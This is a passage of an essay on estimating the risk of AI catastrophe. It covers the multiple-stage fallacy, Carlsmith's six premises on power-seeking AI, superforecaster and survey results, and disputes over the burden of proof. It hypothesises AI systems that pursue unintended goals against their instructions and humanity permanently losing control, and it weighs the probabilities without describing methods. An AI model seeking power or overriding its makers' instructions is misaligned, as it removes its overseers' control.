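Harms would replace the five stages with two. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because something frightened them, and if they do build it, things might turn out fine. On Adelstein's figures, a superintelligence that people built and did not shut down would have about a 97% chance of not killing or disempowering everyone through misalignment. That figure doesn't appear directly in the five stages, and many readers who find each of his percentages moderate may hesitate at 97%. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, assuming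 superintelligence exists, is overconfident or uninformed. He doesn't derive that threshold from anything, so Adelstein has no more reason to accept it than sceptics have to accept Alexander's floor of 5–10%.

Harms reports that Adelstein acknowledged some errors in the review and corrected them. Adelstein still defended the same estimate in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (February 2026), where the host raised the multiple-stage fallacy again under another name, the "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy".

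### The "fallacy fallacy"

Some people think the name has become an excuse for ignoring arithmetic. One commenter on LessWrong jokingly defined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the belief that equations like the chain rule are false, "when in fact they are true". The rule gives the right answer whenever the probabilities in it are right. So if a staged estimate is wrong, either some of the probabilities are wrong or the list treats an optional stage as necessary. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had identified real errors, but that too many readers remembered the name and forgot the errors.

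Another commenter gave an example in which the rule works over a hundred stages. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is one in three, because the first bean has a one in three chance of being blue and, if it is, every later bean is certain to be blue. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times would give the wrong answer.

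Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in this style and advises others not to. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by multiplying about thirty probabilities. (Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Yudkowsky called Kaufman's breakdown an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied that all his figures assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the others. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that two friends had nearly convinced him cryonics would work and that he became doubtful only after trying to put numbers on it. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and to know whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

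A reader who sympathised with Yudkowsky explained why it is so hard to assume success at thirty steps. By Kaufman's figures, a person had about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The reader thought that about nine in ten of the later chances of failure would then be lower. Kaufman had allowed for each earlier success, but perhaps not for a common cause behind them all. This is a fair criticism of his numbers, but it is no reason to reject multiplying probabilities.

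A long list of claims does not always produce a low probability of doom. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* considers eleven claims, any one of which would supposedly be a reason not to expect doom, and estimates a 42% chance that all of them fail. This requires an average probability of about 92% for each failure. The author went that high because several of the claims, such as that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, had never seemed plausible. The 17.42% in the title comes from giving 60% of the weight to much lower estimates by forecasters with good records. A year earlier, multiplying the probabilities for the eleven claims had given 37.5%, but the author published a p(doom) of 3.38% after applying further discounts, most of which they now reject.

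This example shows that people can avoid middling figures, but one person's estimates are weak evidence of what most people do. Experiments are needed to determine whether estimating in steps usually lowers the answer.

### Twenty-four problems or one

People who predict catastrophe can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, by dividing survival into stages. A fictional dialogue on LessWrong contains this accusation against an argument like Yudkowsky's about changes that nobody can test in advance. The pessimist supposes that two dozen things have changed by the time AI is strong enough to kill everyone. In this scenario, people foresee three-quarters of the changes, but some of their solutions fail on the first real attempt, and the changes they did not foresee cause further trouble.

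His opponent asks whether he is committing the fallacy he criticises in others. If someone divides success into 24 parts and gives each an independent 95% chance, the chance that all 24 succeed is 29%. If the true chance is 90%, each part must average about 99.6%, which few people would dare to write down. She suggests that needing such an extreme figure is a sign that the 24 parts were never really separate.

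She compares the argument to claiming that nobody can build an AI that makes pictures people enjoy, because it would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colours and compositions are pleasing, and nobody could solve all those problems at once. But image generators exist, and one training process taught them all of these things without developers having to solve each problem separately. If good behaviour also comes largely from one process, it may carry over to many new situations together, and treating each situation as a separate chance to fail would make failure look far too likely.

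The pessimist answers only that this is a stupid question. A reader gave a better reply by pointing out that the first image generators were terrible, that people improved them over many attempts, and that a picture of a hand with seven fingers doesn't hurt anyone. So the example is good evidence that seemingly separate problems can have a common solution, but not that the solution will work the first time.

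Another commenter noted that if a team fixes each fault only after it appears, that is a reason to expect the next fault to appear before anyone prevents it. A team that had prevented every fault in advance would deserve more confidence. Someone estimating the later stages therefore has to ask why the earlier stages went well before raising the probability of success.

### The reverse fallacy

The reverse multiple-stage fallacy makes a claim seem too likely by listing many routes to it and overrating each. Suppose there are eight independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a designed disease, an attack on power grids or a war started by forged messages, and the true chance of each is 0.5%. The chance that at least one happens is about 4%. A writer who thinks 0.5% is too precise and gives each a modest-looking 5% gets 34%. If the writer then splits the designed disease into a virus,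 a bacterium and a fungus, at 5% each, the total rises to 40%.

The writer should also have considered why the first few routes might not have led to disaster. Perhaps no AI was hostile, or people were good at stopping hostile ones. Either would make the remaining routes less dangerous than they seemed.

According to the forum post that proposed the term, people rarely do this calculation openly. More often they just say that the case for a conclusion is "disjunctive" and leave the audience to imagine that the alternatives add up to a high probability. One reader gave the example of an essay that lists at least twelve ways humanity might be evil, each with some chance of being true. Another reader wasn't convinced that the label fitted, but agreed that the twelve were not very independent.

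Whether a mistake is the multiple-stage fallacy or its reverse depends on which outcome the writer describes. Harms's parody is a multiple-stage fallacy about survival because it divides survival into a hundred yearly stages. Each year is also an opportunity for doom with too high a probability, so the same parody is a reverse fallacy about doom.

### A test for a list of stages or routes

Five checks, which apply equally to a list of reasons for hope and a list of reasons for fear, will catch most of these errors:

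1. Remove one item at a time. In a list of necessary stages, the conclusion should become impossible without any one of them. In a list of routes, each should be enough by itself, or its probability should include whatever else it needs.
2. Before estimating an item, suppose that the earlier stages have happened, or that the earlier routes have not, and write down the most likely reason. If that reason would also affect the next item, change the estimate.
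3. Merge two neighbouring items and estimate them as one. A person who gives 70% to each of two alignment efforts should also be willing to say 91% for the pair.
4. Estimate the opposite outcome by the same method. If someone divides catastrophe into stages and gets 3%, then divides survival into stages and gets 10%, the two lists leave 87% for outcomes that do not exist.
5. Look for figures that are all of similar size. If every stage has between 40% and 80%, or every route has 5%, ask what evidence would justify 99% or 0.1% for any of them, and whether some of that evidence is already available.

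## Whether estimating step by step lowers the answer

Psychologists studied how people judge chains and lists of events long before anyone argued about AI in these terms. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the gambles in their review *Judgment under Uncertainty*. All of them involved drawing marbles from a bag:

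- Single event: drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, a 50% chance.
- Conjunction: drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, a 48% chance.
- Disjunction: drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, a 52% chance.

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they picked the less likely event. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people start from the chance of red on one draw, 90% or 10%, and do not move far enough from it. Because the true chances are so close, the choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

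People who overestimate conjunctions will overestimate the chance of a catastrophe that needs many steps, which supports the charge against high concern. But they will also overestimate the chance of survival if it needs as many things to go right as Soares thinks. If they underestimate disjunctions, they will underestimate the chance of disaster when there are many routes to it, and the chance of escape when there are many ways out. The marble results therefore support whichever camp is right about whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen together.

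Later experiments found the same error with other kinds of events. Beyth-Marom's *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* tested repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People's strategies varied with the situation, but all of them led people to overestimate the probability that all the events would happen. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that more experience with the separate events did not reduce the overestimation, but memory aids that kept the separate probabilities in view did. Most participants seemed to take something like a weighted average of the probabilities when they should have multiplied them.

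### Detailed stories and unpacked causes

Vivid details can lead people into the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, at 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though a suspension following an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion gave the second group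 a reason for the suspension, which the first group had to think of themselves.

Each plausible detail added to a story may make readers more confident in it when it should make them less confident. This effect is the best laboratory support for sceptics who distrust the Sable story, but it applies equally to a detailed story in which a small accident frightens governments, they agree on rules, and engineers fix the fault.

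Listing the ways an event could happen can also raise its judged probability. In an experiment from the 1990s, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and their average was 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The figures for unnatural causes were 32% and 53%. Support theory, which psychologists developed to explain such results, holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind, so it usually makes the event seem more probable. The event seems less probable when its alternatives are described in more detail.

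These results support the complaint that a long list of ways AI could kill everyone makes the risk seem higher than it is. They also cast doubt on Hanania's eight reasons why AI might not kill everyone, because people who see the ways a patient could recover also think recovery is more likely.

Support theory also suggests why splitting a catastrophe into stages might lower estimates of its probability. Someone who considers six stages has to think six times about how the process could stop. This splits survival into six separate cases, which can make it seem more likely. The lower estimate could then be a bias, or it could correct for ways of surviving that the person had overlooked.

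Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing typical cases sometimes made no difference, while listing unusual ones lowered people's estimates. People asked about deaths from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" may think mainly of rarer diseases and forget how many people die of cancer. In experiments published in 2022, people also thought an outcome less likely after learning that each way it could happen had a low probability. So a list of unusual disasters, each with a small percentage, might make readers less worried.

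None of these experiments tests the multiple-stage fallacy directly. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw and that the draws were independent, so multiplying would have given them the right answer. People who estimate AI risk have to come up with the probability of every step themselves, and that may be where they go wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The staged estimate that people discuss most in this debate comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns the period up to 2070, and each of its probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

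1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic grasp of what power would do for them: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
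4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's original probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Changing his original figures by at most ten percentage points each, to 75%, 90%, 50%, 70%, 45% and 95%, would be enough to bring the product to 10%.

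Carlsmith warned readers that his method might suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. But he added that using few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true. A possible bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

He also accepts that the product of his probabilities is only a lower bound, since somebody might, for example, build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for such cases. He says he would be much less worried if any of the premises were false, so he thinks together they cover most of the danger.

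To check whether the number of premises mattered, he recast the argument with three. He gave 65% to the systems being possible and affordable, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The result was again about 5%. He also reversed both versions to describe ways of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95% for survival each time.

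This is weak evidence that six premises did not bias him, because Carlsmith was used to the longer version and deliberately tried to keep his answers consistent. Two figures still changed. Multiplying his original probabilities for the last three premises gives 25%, but he put 20% on the single premise that replaced them. Merging the steps made him slightly less worried about that part of the argument, the opposite of what one would expect from the fallacy. The other change partly offset this. His 35% was a little higher than the 32% that comes from multiplying his probabilities for the second and third premises, as it should be, since it also covers cases in which the incentives are weak.

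His uncertainty about the figures affects the answer more than either change. When he gave all the premises low values and then high ones, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and estimated a risk of at least 77%. He used nearly the same three steps as Carlsmith's shorter version, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. To reach 77% with six premises, he would have needed to average about 96% per premise.

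Carlsmith got about 5% from the same three steps, so the shorter list does not explain why Soares's answer was so much higher. They disagree most about the last step, to which Carlsmith gave 20% and Soares 95%. Soares doubts people's competence, and he also thinks that few AI systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage but still too weak to win. People might therefore never get the frightening but survivable accident that Carlsmith hopes would make them take the danger seriously.

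The other reviewers' answers ranged from well below 1% to 65%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, and arrived at 0.00002%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave at least 65% to every premise and arrived at 30%. Answering in six steps did not prevent Thorstad from giving extreme figures or Lifland from giving high ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, gave the clearest sign of a gap between the two methods. His six probabilities, from 75% to 98%, multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. But eight of the nine reviewers who put a single figure on every premise gave an overall estimate within one percentage point of the product. Most of them probably multiplied their figures and reported the result. If so, their answers are not evidence of what they would have estimated otherwise.

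### What the superforecasters answered

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people chosen for an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten AI experts and eleven non-experts, forecast alone. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023.

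The table compares the group's medians with Carlsmith's original figures. A median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
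| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these figures | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. They thought people would probably build hazardous systems but would very probably stop them. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record counts for less. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about whether people would keep control.

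The overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of the medians. It is tempting to read this as a measurement of the multiple-stage fallacy, but medians need not multiply to the overall median even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate a claim in two steps:

| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
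| Cat | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The median estimates for the two steps multiply to 4%, but the median overall estimate is 18%. If Cat had given 90% to both steps, the medians would have multiplied to 81%, and the median overall estimate would still have been 18%. Multiplying the medians can therefore give a lower or a higher figure than the median overall estimate, depending on who gives high or low estimates for which step.

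The product of the superforecasters' median estimates for the individual steps was three times their median overall estimate when they worked alone, but only a fifth of it after the discussion. These results therefore don't show that splitting an estimate into steps consistently lowers it.

Comparing each person's step-by-step estimate with their own direct estimate avoids this difficulty. Good Judgment asked the forecasters to make this comparison, but had not asked Carlsmith's earlier reviewers to do so. It described the multiple-stage fallacy, then asked whether the product of their answers differed significantly from what they would have said directly, and in which direction. Mentioning a downward bias first may have encouraged forecasters to find one.

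The individual forecasts from September 2022 contain little sign of it. Seventeen forecasters gave a single figure for every premise and for the overall risk. For thirteen of them, the overall figure is the product of the six answers, or very close to it. The other four gave these estimates:

| Overall estimate | Product of the same person's six answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.007% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2.8% |
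| 12% | 16% |

Three of the four forecasters thought the risk was higher than their steps implied, two of them by a very large factor, and the fourth thought it was lower. The fallacy may explain the two large gaps, or these forecasters may have had other routes to disaster in mind. The forecaster who gave 15% overall had put the chance of humanity losing power by the six-premise route at only 4%, so that route could not account for the 15% even if every such loss were an existential catastrophe.

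The agreement among the other thirteen has the same weakness as the agreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. A forecaster who enters 80%, 95%, 80%, 20%, 33% and 20%, and then reports exactly 0.8%, almost certainly got that figure by multiplying the other six. They may have checked the product against a first impression and found it reasonable, or they may have had no first impression.

The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer for the six premises. This does not show that two steps give a higher answer than six, because the 2.4% covers another 130 years and a different kind of AI system.

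### Bates's survey of 42 people

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked people interested in AI risk for both kinds of estimate. He describes the survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, his entry for an essay competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as full or marginal experts. Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises by assuming that AGI exists, dropping the 2070 deadline and adding a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately tells an AI to do something catastrophic.

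| Step, if the earlier ones hold | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
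| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

For the whole group, multiplying the step estimates gave an answer about a fifth lower than asking directly, and for the experts about a quarter lower. Bates took this as a sign that people's answers were fairly consistent. The experts' answer was well above the whole group's by either method, so the choice of people mattered more than the choice of method. Most of the difference between the groups came from the step at which humanity loses power.

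Very small errors could produce gaps of this size. If all 42 people had raised each of their six answers by a factor of 1.04, for example from 57% to 59%, the product would have matched the direct estimate, and nobody can estimate the chance of a world takeover that precisely.

Bates also multiplied the group's average answers, so his products have some of the same problems as Good Judgment's medians. He lists other faults in the survey. Only some respondents assumed that no other disaster would strike first, and respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. He also changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% but left 99.9% unchanged, so someone who answered 99.9% was counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

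### How 18.7% became 1.6%

Bates's headline figure for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is much lower than either of these, at about 1.6%. He used a method that other researchers had developed to estimate how many alien civilisations there might be. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

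The results are lopsided because later answers can't cancel out a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and an answer of 100% at the sixth step leaves the total unchanged. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is terrifyingly high.

He combined the 5,000 results into a single figure by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 1% chance has odds of 1/99. He multiplied all the odds together, took the 5,000th root, and converted the result back into a probability. This method gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities.

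Readers objected that this is the wrong way to summarise one person's uncertainty. Bates defended himself with the example of a house that may have been wired by a terrible electrician. If that electrician did the work, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and if somebody else did, the chance is 1%. If the owner thinks the two equally likely, the chance of a fire this year is the ordinary average, 25.5%, by the law of total probability. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and an insurance company that used that figure to price policies for many such houses would lose a lot of money.

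In Bates's own results, there is a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the total risk, which is already more than 1.6%. One critic calculated that the ordinary average of Bates's simulated results was 9.7%.

The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining forecasts from different people. Its defenders say that it has performed well on questions whose answers are now known, and that an ordinary average gives too much weight to one alarmed person in a group of ten. However, the geometric mean can give too much weight to a very low forecast, since a single answer of 0% would make the result zero. Even its defenders thought that Bates should have combined each person's overall estimate rather than a shuffled mixture of everyone's estimates for the individual steps.

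Shuffling estimates between people lowers the answer if those who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of six steps and another gives 30% to each. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. If a computer instead picks each step's estimate at random from one person or the other, the average result is only 4.7%, because most of the simulated forecasters combine high and low estimates in a way that neither person does.

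One critic told Bates he had to accept either that most of his respondents had given probabilities that were too high or that the risk was well above 1.6%. Bates chose the first, arguing that respondents should have given ranges instead of single figures, and that uncertainty at the low end builds up over several steps while uncertainty at the high end does not. His claim about uncertainty is correct for the typical result of a simulation, but if the steps are drawn independently, the mean result depends only on the mean answer at each step.

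Bates has a stronger case when he says that the spread of possible risks matters for deciding what to do. The owner of the house should find out who wired it before buying expensive insurance, even though the chance of a fire, given what the owner knows now, is still 25.5%. Similarly, learning whether people could contain a misaligned AI may be more useful than arguing about the average risk.

### What the gap can show

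Bates's survey gives the clearest comparison, and multiplying the steps there gave an answer between a fifth and a quarter lower than asking for the overall probability directly. Kokotajlo's gap was about a third. A few superforecasters had far larger gaps, but most had none, probably because they had calculated their overall answers from their estimates for each step. A reduction of a quarter would turn a 20% estimate into 15%, which is far too small a change to explain the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

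A step-by-step estimate should be somewhat lower than a direct one even if nobody makes a mistake, because it multiplies probabilities along only one of the routes to the outcome. Carlsmith thought that including other routes by which AI might seize power would raise his 5% to about 6% or 7%. His step-by-step estimate was therefore between about a sixth and a third lower than his full estimate, and Bates's gaps fall within that range.

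If a real inconsistency remains, either figure could be wrong. The product will be too low if people do not fully imagine the earlier steps coming true when they estimate the later ones. The direct estimate may be too high, because people in laboratory studies usually overestimate the probability of a conjunction. In a survey about AI risk, it may also just be the p(doom) that someone has been quoting for years. Kokotajlo trusted his direct estimate over his product, but a sceptic could use the same two figures to argue that he should have lowered his direct estimate.

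Forecasting questions with known answers are a better test of step-by-step estimates. The blogger niplav (2024) argues that splitting questions into steps works surprisingly well in forecasting, despite good arguments against it. A forecaster who discussed Carlsmith's report suggested that this is because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash turning into a war, and going through the steps in between lowers their estimates. If so, the lower answer is usually the better one. Whether this holds for AI depends on whether people overestimate the chance of unprecedented events in the same way.

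It would take about 500 comparable events to distinguish a real chance of 23.2% from one of 18.7%, so no single outcome could show which of Bates's two figures was better. Researchers could, however, ask one group of people to estimate the chances of many near-term events directly and another group to estimate them in six steps, then wait to see which group was more accurate.

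## Why each camp's own case looks short to it

Carlsmith could state the same argument in six premises or in three because premises have no natural size. A premise is whatever someone chooses to put in one sentence, and a doubtful reader can usually find several claims inside it. "AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend" is one premise in many versions of the case for danger, but a sceptic might insist on four:

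1. The AI will have goals, in the sense that it steers towards the same outcomes in many different situations.
2. Training will give it goals that differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Its makers will not find and correct the difference before they put it to use.
4. Once in use, it will act on those goals even where they conflict with its instructions.

On this reading, the short sentence is true only if all four longer ones are, so both versions have the same probability. If the four have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 80% and 90%, each given the ones before it, the short sentence has a probability of about 52%. Someone who gives the short sentence 80% would need to average about 95% on the four. If that seems too high, they should change one of their estimates.

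Reassuring claims can also be split into several premises. "Engineers will fix AI's faults as they appear" requires the faults to appear while people can still survive them, the engineers to recognise them, the fixes to keep working on more capable systems, and companies to apply the fixes even when that delays a product. A person with low concern might answer that nobody will need to fix unintended goals if AI never has any. That may be right, but it is a different premise, which can itself be split into smaller ones.

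### What each camp leaves unsaid

People tend to leave out premises they already believe. A researcher who has spent ten years discussing AI as something that seeks goals may write down only the second of the four premises, because the first seems to be part of what "advanced AI" means. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool will notice the omission. The same engineer may not think to mention the assumption that faults show up early, because in their work faults usually have.

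In one forum exchange, a participant asked for an argument for AI doom in a sentence or two, since longer arguments have more places to go wrong. Someone replied that nobody knows how to give an AI any particular set of values, and that most of the people building the most capable systems do not see this as a real problem. The respondent took for granted that superintelligence was likely within a few decades. A critic objected that the respondent had also assumed that "human values" are coherent and that AI systems will be agents with values at all.

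Both sides of that exchange were partly right. An argument written for strangers has to be longer than one written for colleagues, and many of the extra sentences only explain or illustrate, so the conclusion would survive if they were false. But a conclusion does not become more likely when the writer and the reader agree to leave a premise unstated, because its probability depends on every premise it needs, stated or not.

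People who are less worried about AI catastrophe also have very short arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reduce their thesis to the idea that a long chain of causes separates advances in AI's abilities from their effects on society, so people have many opportunities to shape those effects. They call this "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological.

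It does sound modest, but their conclusions about safety also depend on their claims that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it, that an AI could not overcome external limits just by improving its own design, and that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. People with high concern dispute all of these claims. Alexander's letter to Pinker left out steps in the same way.

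Listing premises is still useful for finding out where people disagree. A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* did this for the case for halting AI research until someone solves alignment. The commenter listed six premises: (1) superintelligence may not be far off, (2) it could exterminate humanity, (3) nobody knows how to align it, (4) a superintelligence built before anyone knows how would almost certainly be unaligned, (5) an unaligned one would decide to exterminate humanity, and (6) that would be bad. Counting premises treats them all alike, though hardly anyone rejects the sixth and much of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth. The list also needs at least one more premise, that a halt would work without doing greater harm.

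High-concern writers have difficulty filling in the steps when critics ask for them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but points out that a convincing, detailed recipe for destroying humanity would be dangerous to publish. And any route to extinction that a person can describe in full does not require superhuman intelligence. So writers keep the steps vague, and critics dismiss the argument for being vague. Writers have a good excuse for leaving out details about weapons, but not for leaving out the reasons for thinking that an AI would want to use them.

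### The burden of proof

Each camp also thinks its own view should stand if neither side proves anything, so it places the burden of proof on the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought worried specialists together with a group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the worried group applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

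Three years later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) still treated whether AI is "normal" as the fundamental question.

The best case for continuity is that people who expected disaster have often been wrong. As a teenager in the 1980s, Nielsen worried about nuclear war, acid rain, the ozone hole and overpopulation. Many of the worst predictions did not come true, in some cases because people solved the problem in ways very few had foreseen. He came to think that pessimists easily confuse "my friends and I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". Institutions also adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

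However, a good record does not reduce the risk to zero. By the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, someone who has seen n trials without a failure, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2). After a hundred major technologies that did not destroy humanity, that gives about 1% for the next one. Counting 3,000 centuries of human survival instead gives about 0.03% for the next century. The rule does not determine which count to use, and neither record includes a system more intelligent than people.

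To people worried about AI catastrophe, the natural comparison is with meetings between the strong and the weak. *Wizards and prophets of AI* lists Western empires and the civilisations they overran, modern humans and the Neanderthals, and human hunters and the large animals they wiped out. A related argument is that anyone who would worry about advanced aliens coming to Earth should worry about advanced AI. The best case for treating loss of control as the default is that people control the planet mainly because of their intelligence, so it would be strange to assume that they would keep control after building something much more intelligent. But rats and pigeons have done well alongside humans, and the Neanderthals did not design and train the modern humans who replaced them.

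Ignorance about superintelligence does not settle which outcome to assume by default. *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a post by a calculus and statistics teacher, argues that nobody can be very confident of doom when so much is unknown, just as nobody could say what would happen if a hungry tiger walked into a room with four friends in it. One reader answered that if nobody knows anything about superintelligence, the chance of survival should be 50%. Another pointed out that the figure depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If every number of survivors is equally likely, from zero up to the population of a civilisation spread across galaxies, the chance of extinction is almost nothing.

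A third reader said that whoever chooses the baseline and assigns the burden of proof "is the sovereign". That reader thought the burden fell on people who predict catastrophe, but that they had already produced more than enough evidence to meet it. So a person can accept the other side's default and still reject its conclusion.

A default is justified to the extent that AI shares the features that produced the outcomes in the earlier cases. People have usually managed new technologies because they could see the faults, limit the damage and stay in control while they made repairs. More intelligent species displaced others because they had aims of their own and competed for the same land and food. Deciding which of these cases AI resembles requires premises about goals, warning signs and power, and the two camps already dispute those premises.

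People can also combine defaults instead of choosing one. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that AI resembles earlier technologies, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it resembles the arrival of a smarter species, with a 50% risk. Their overall estimate should be about 11%. Strong evidence also makes the starting point matter less. If one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, evidence that is a thousand times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't should raise their estimates to 91% and 99.9%.

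Some of the quarrel comes from confusing what people should believe with what they should allow. A medicines regulator can require a company to show that a new drug is safe without believing that the drug is probably poisonous. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 2% can demand that developers prove their systems safe, and making that demand is no reason to raise the estimate to 90%. A contributor to the discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* finds a similar distinction between conservative predictions and conservative decisions helpful, but doubts that it explains much about attitudes to AI. The contributor thinks most machine learning researchers have no definite probability of catastrophe in mind and set the idea aside because they see little evidence for it.

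### Who stays to argue

People judge a case partly by the objections they hear, and critics who have left the conversation raise few. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell describes how critics drop out. People who encounter an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments. Those who find the arguments weak leave, while the others raise their remaining doubts and hear a second round, and so on. After several rounds, most people who know the arguments well believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

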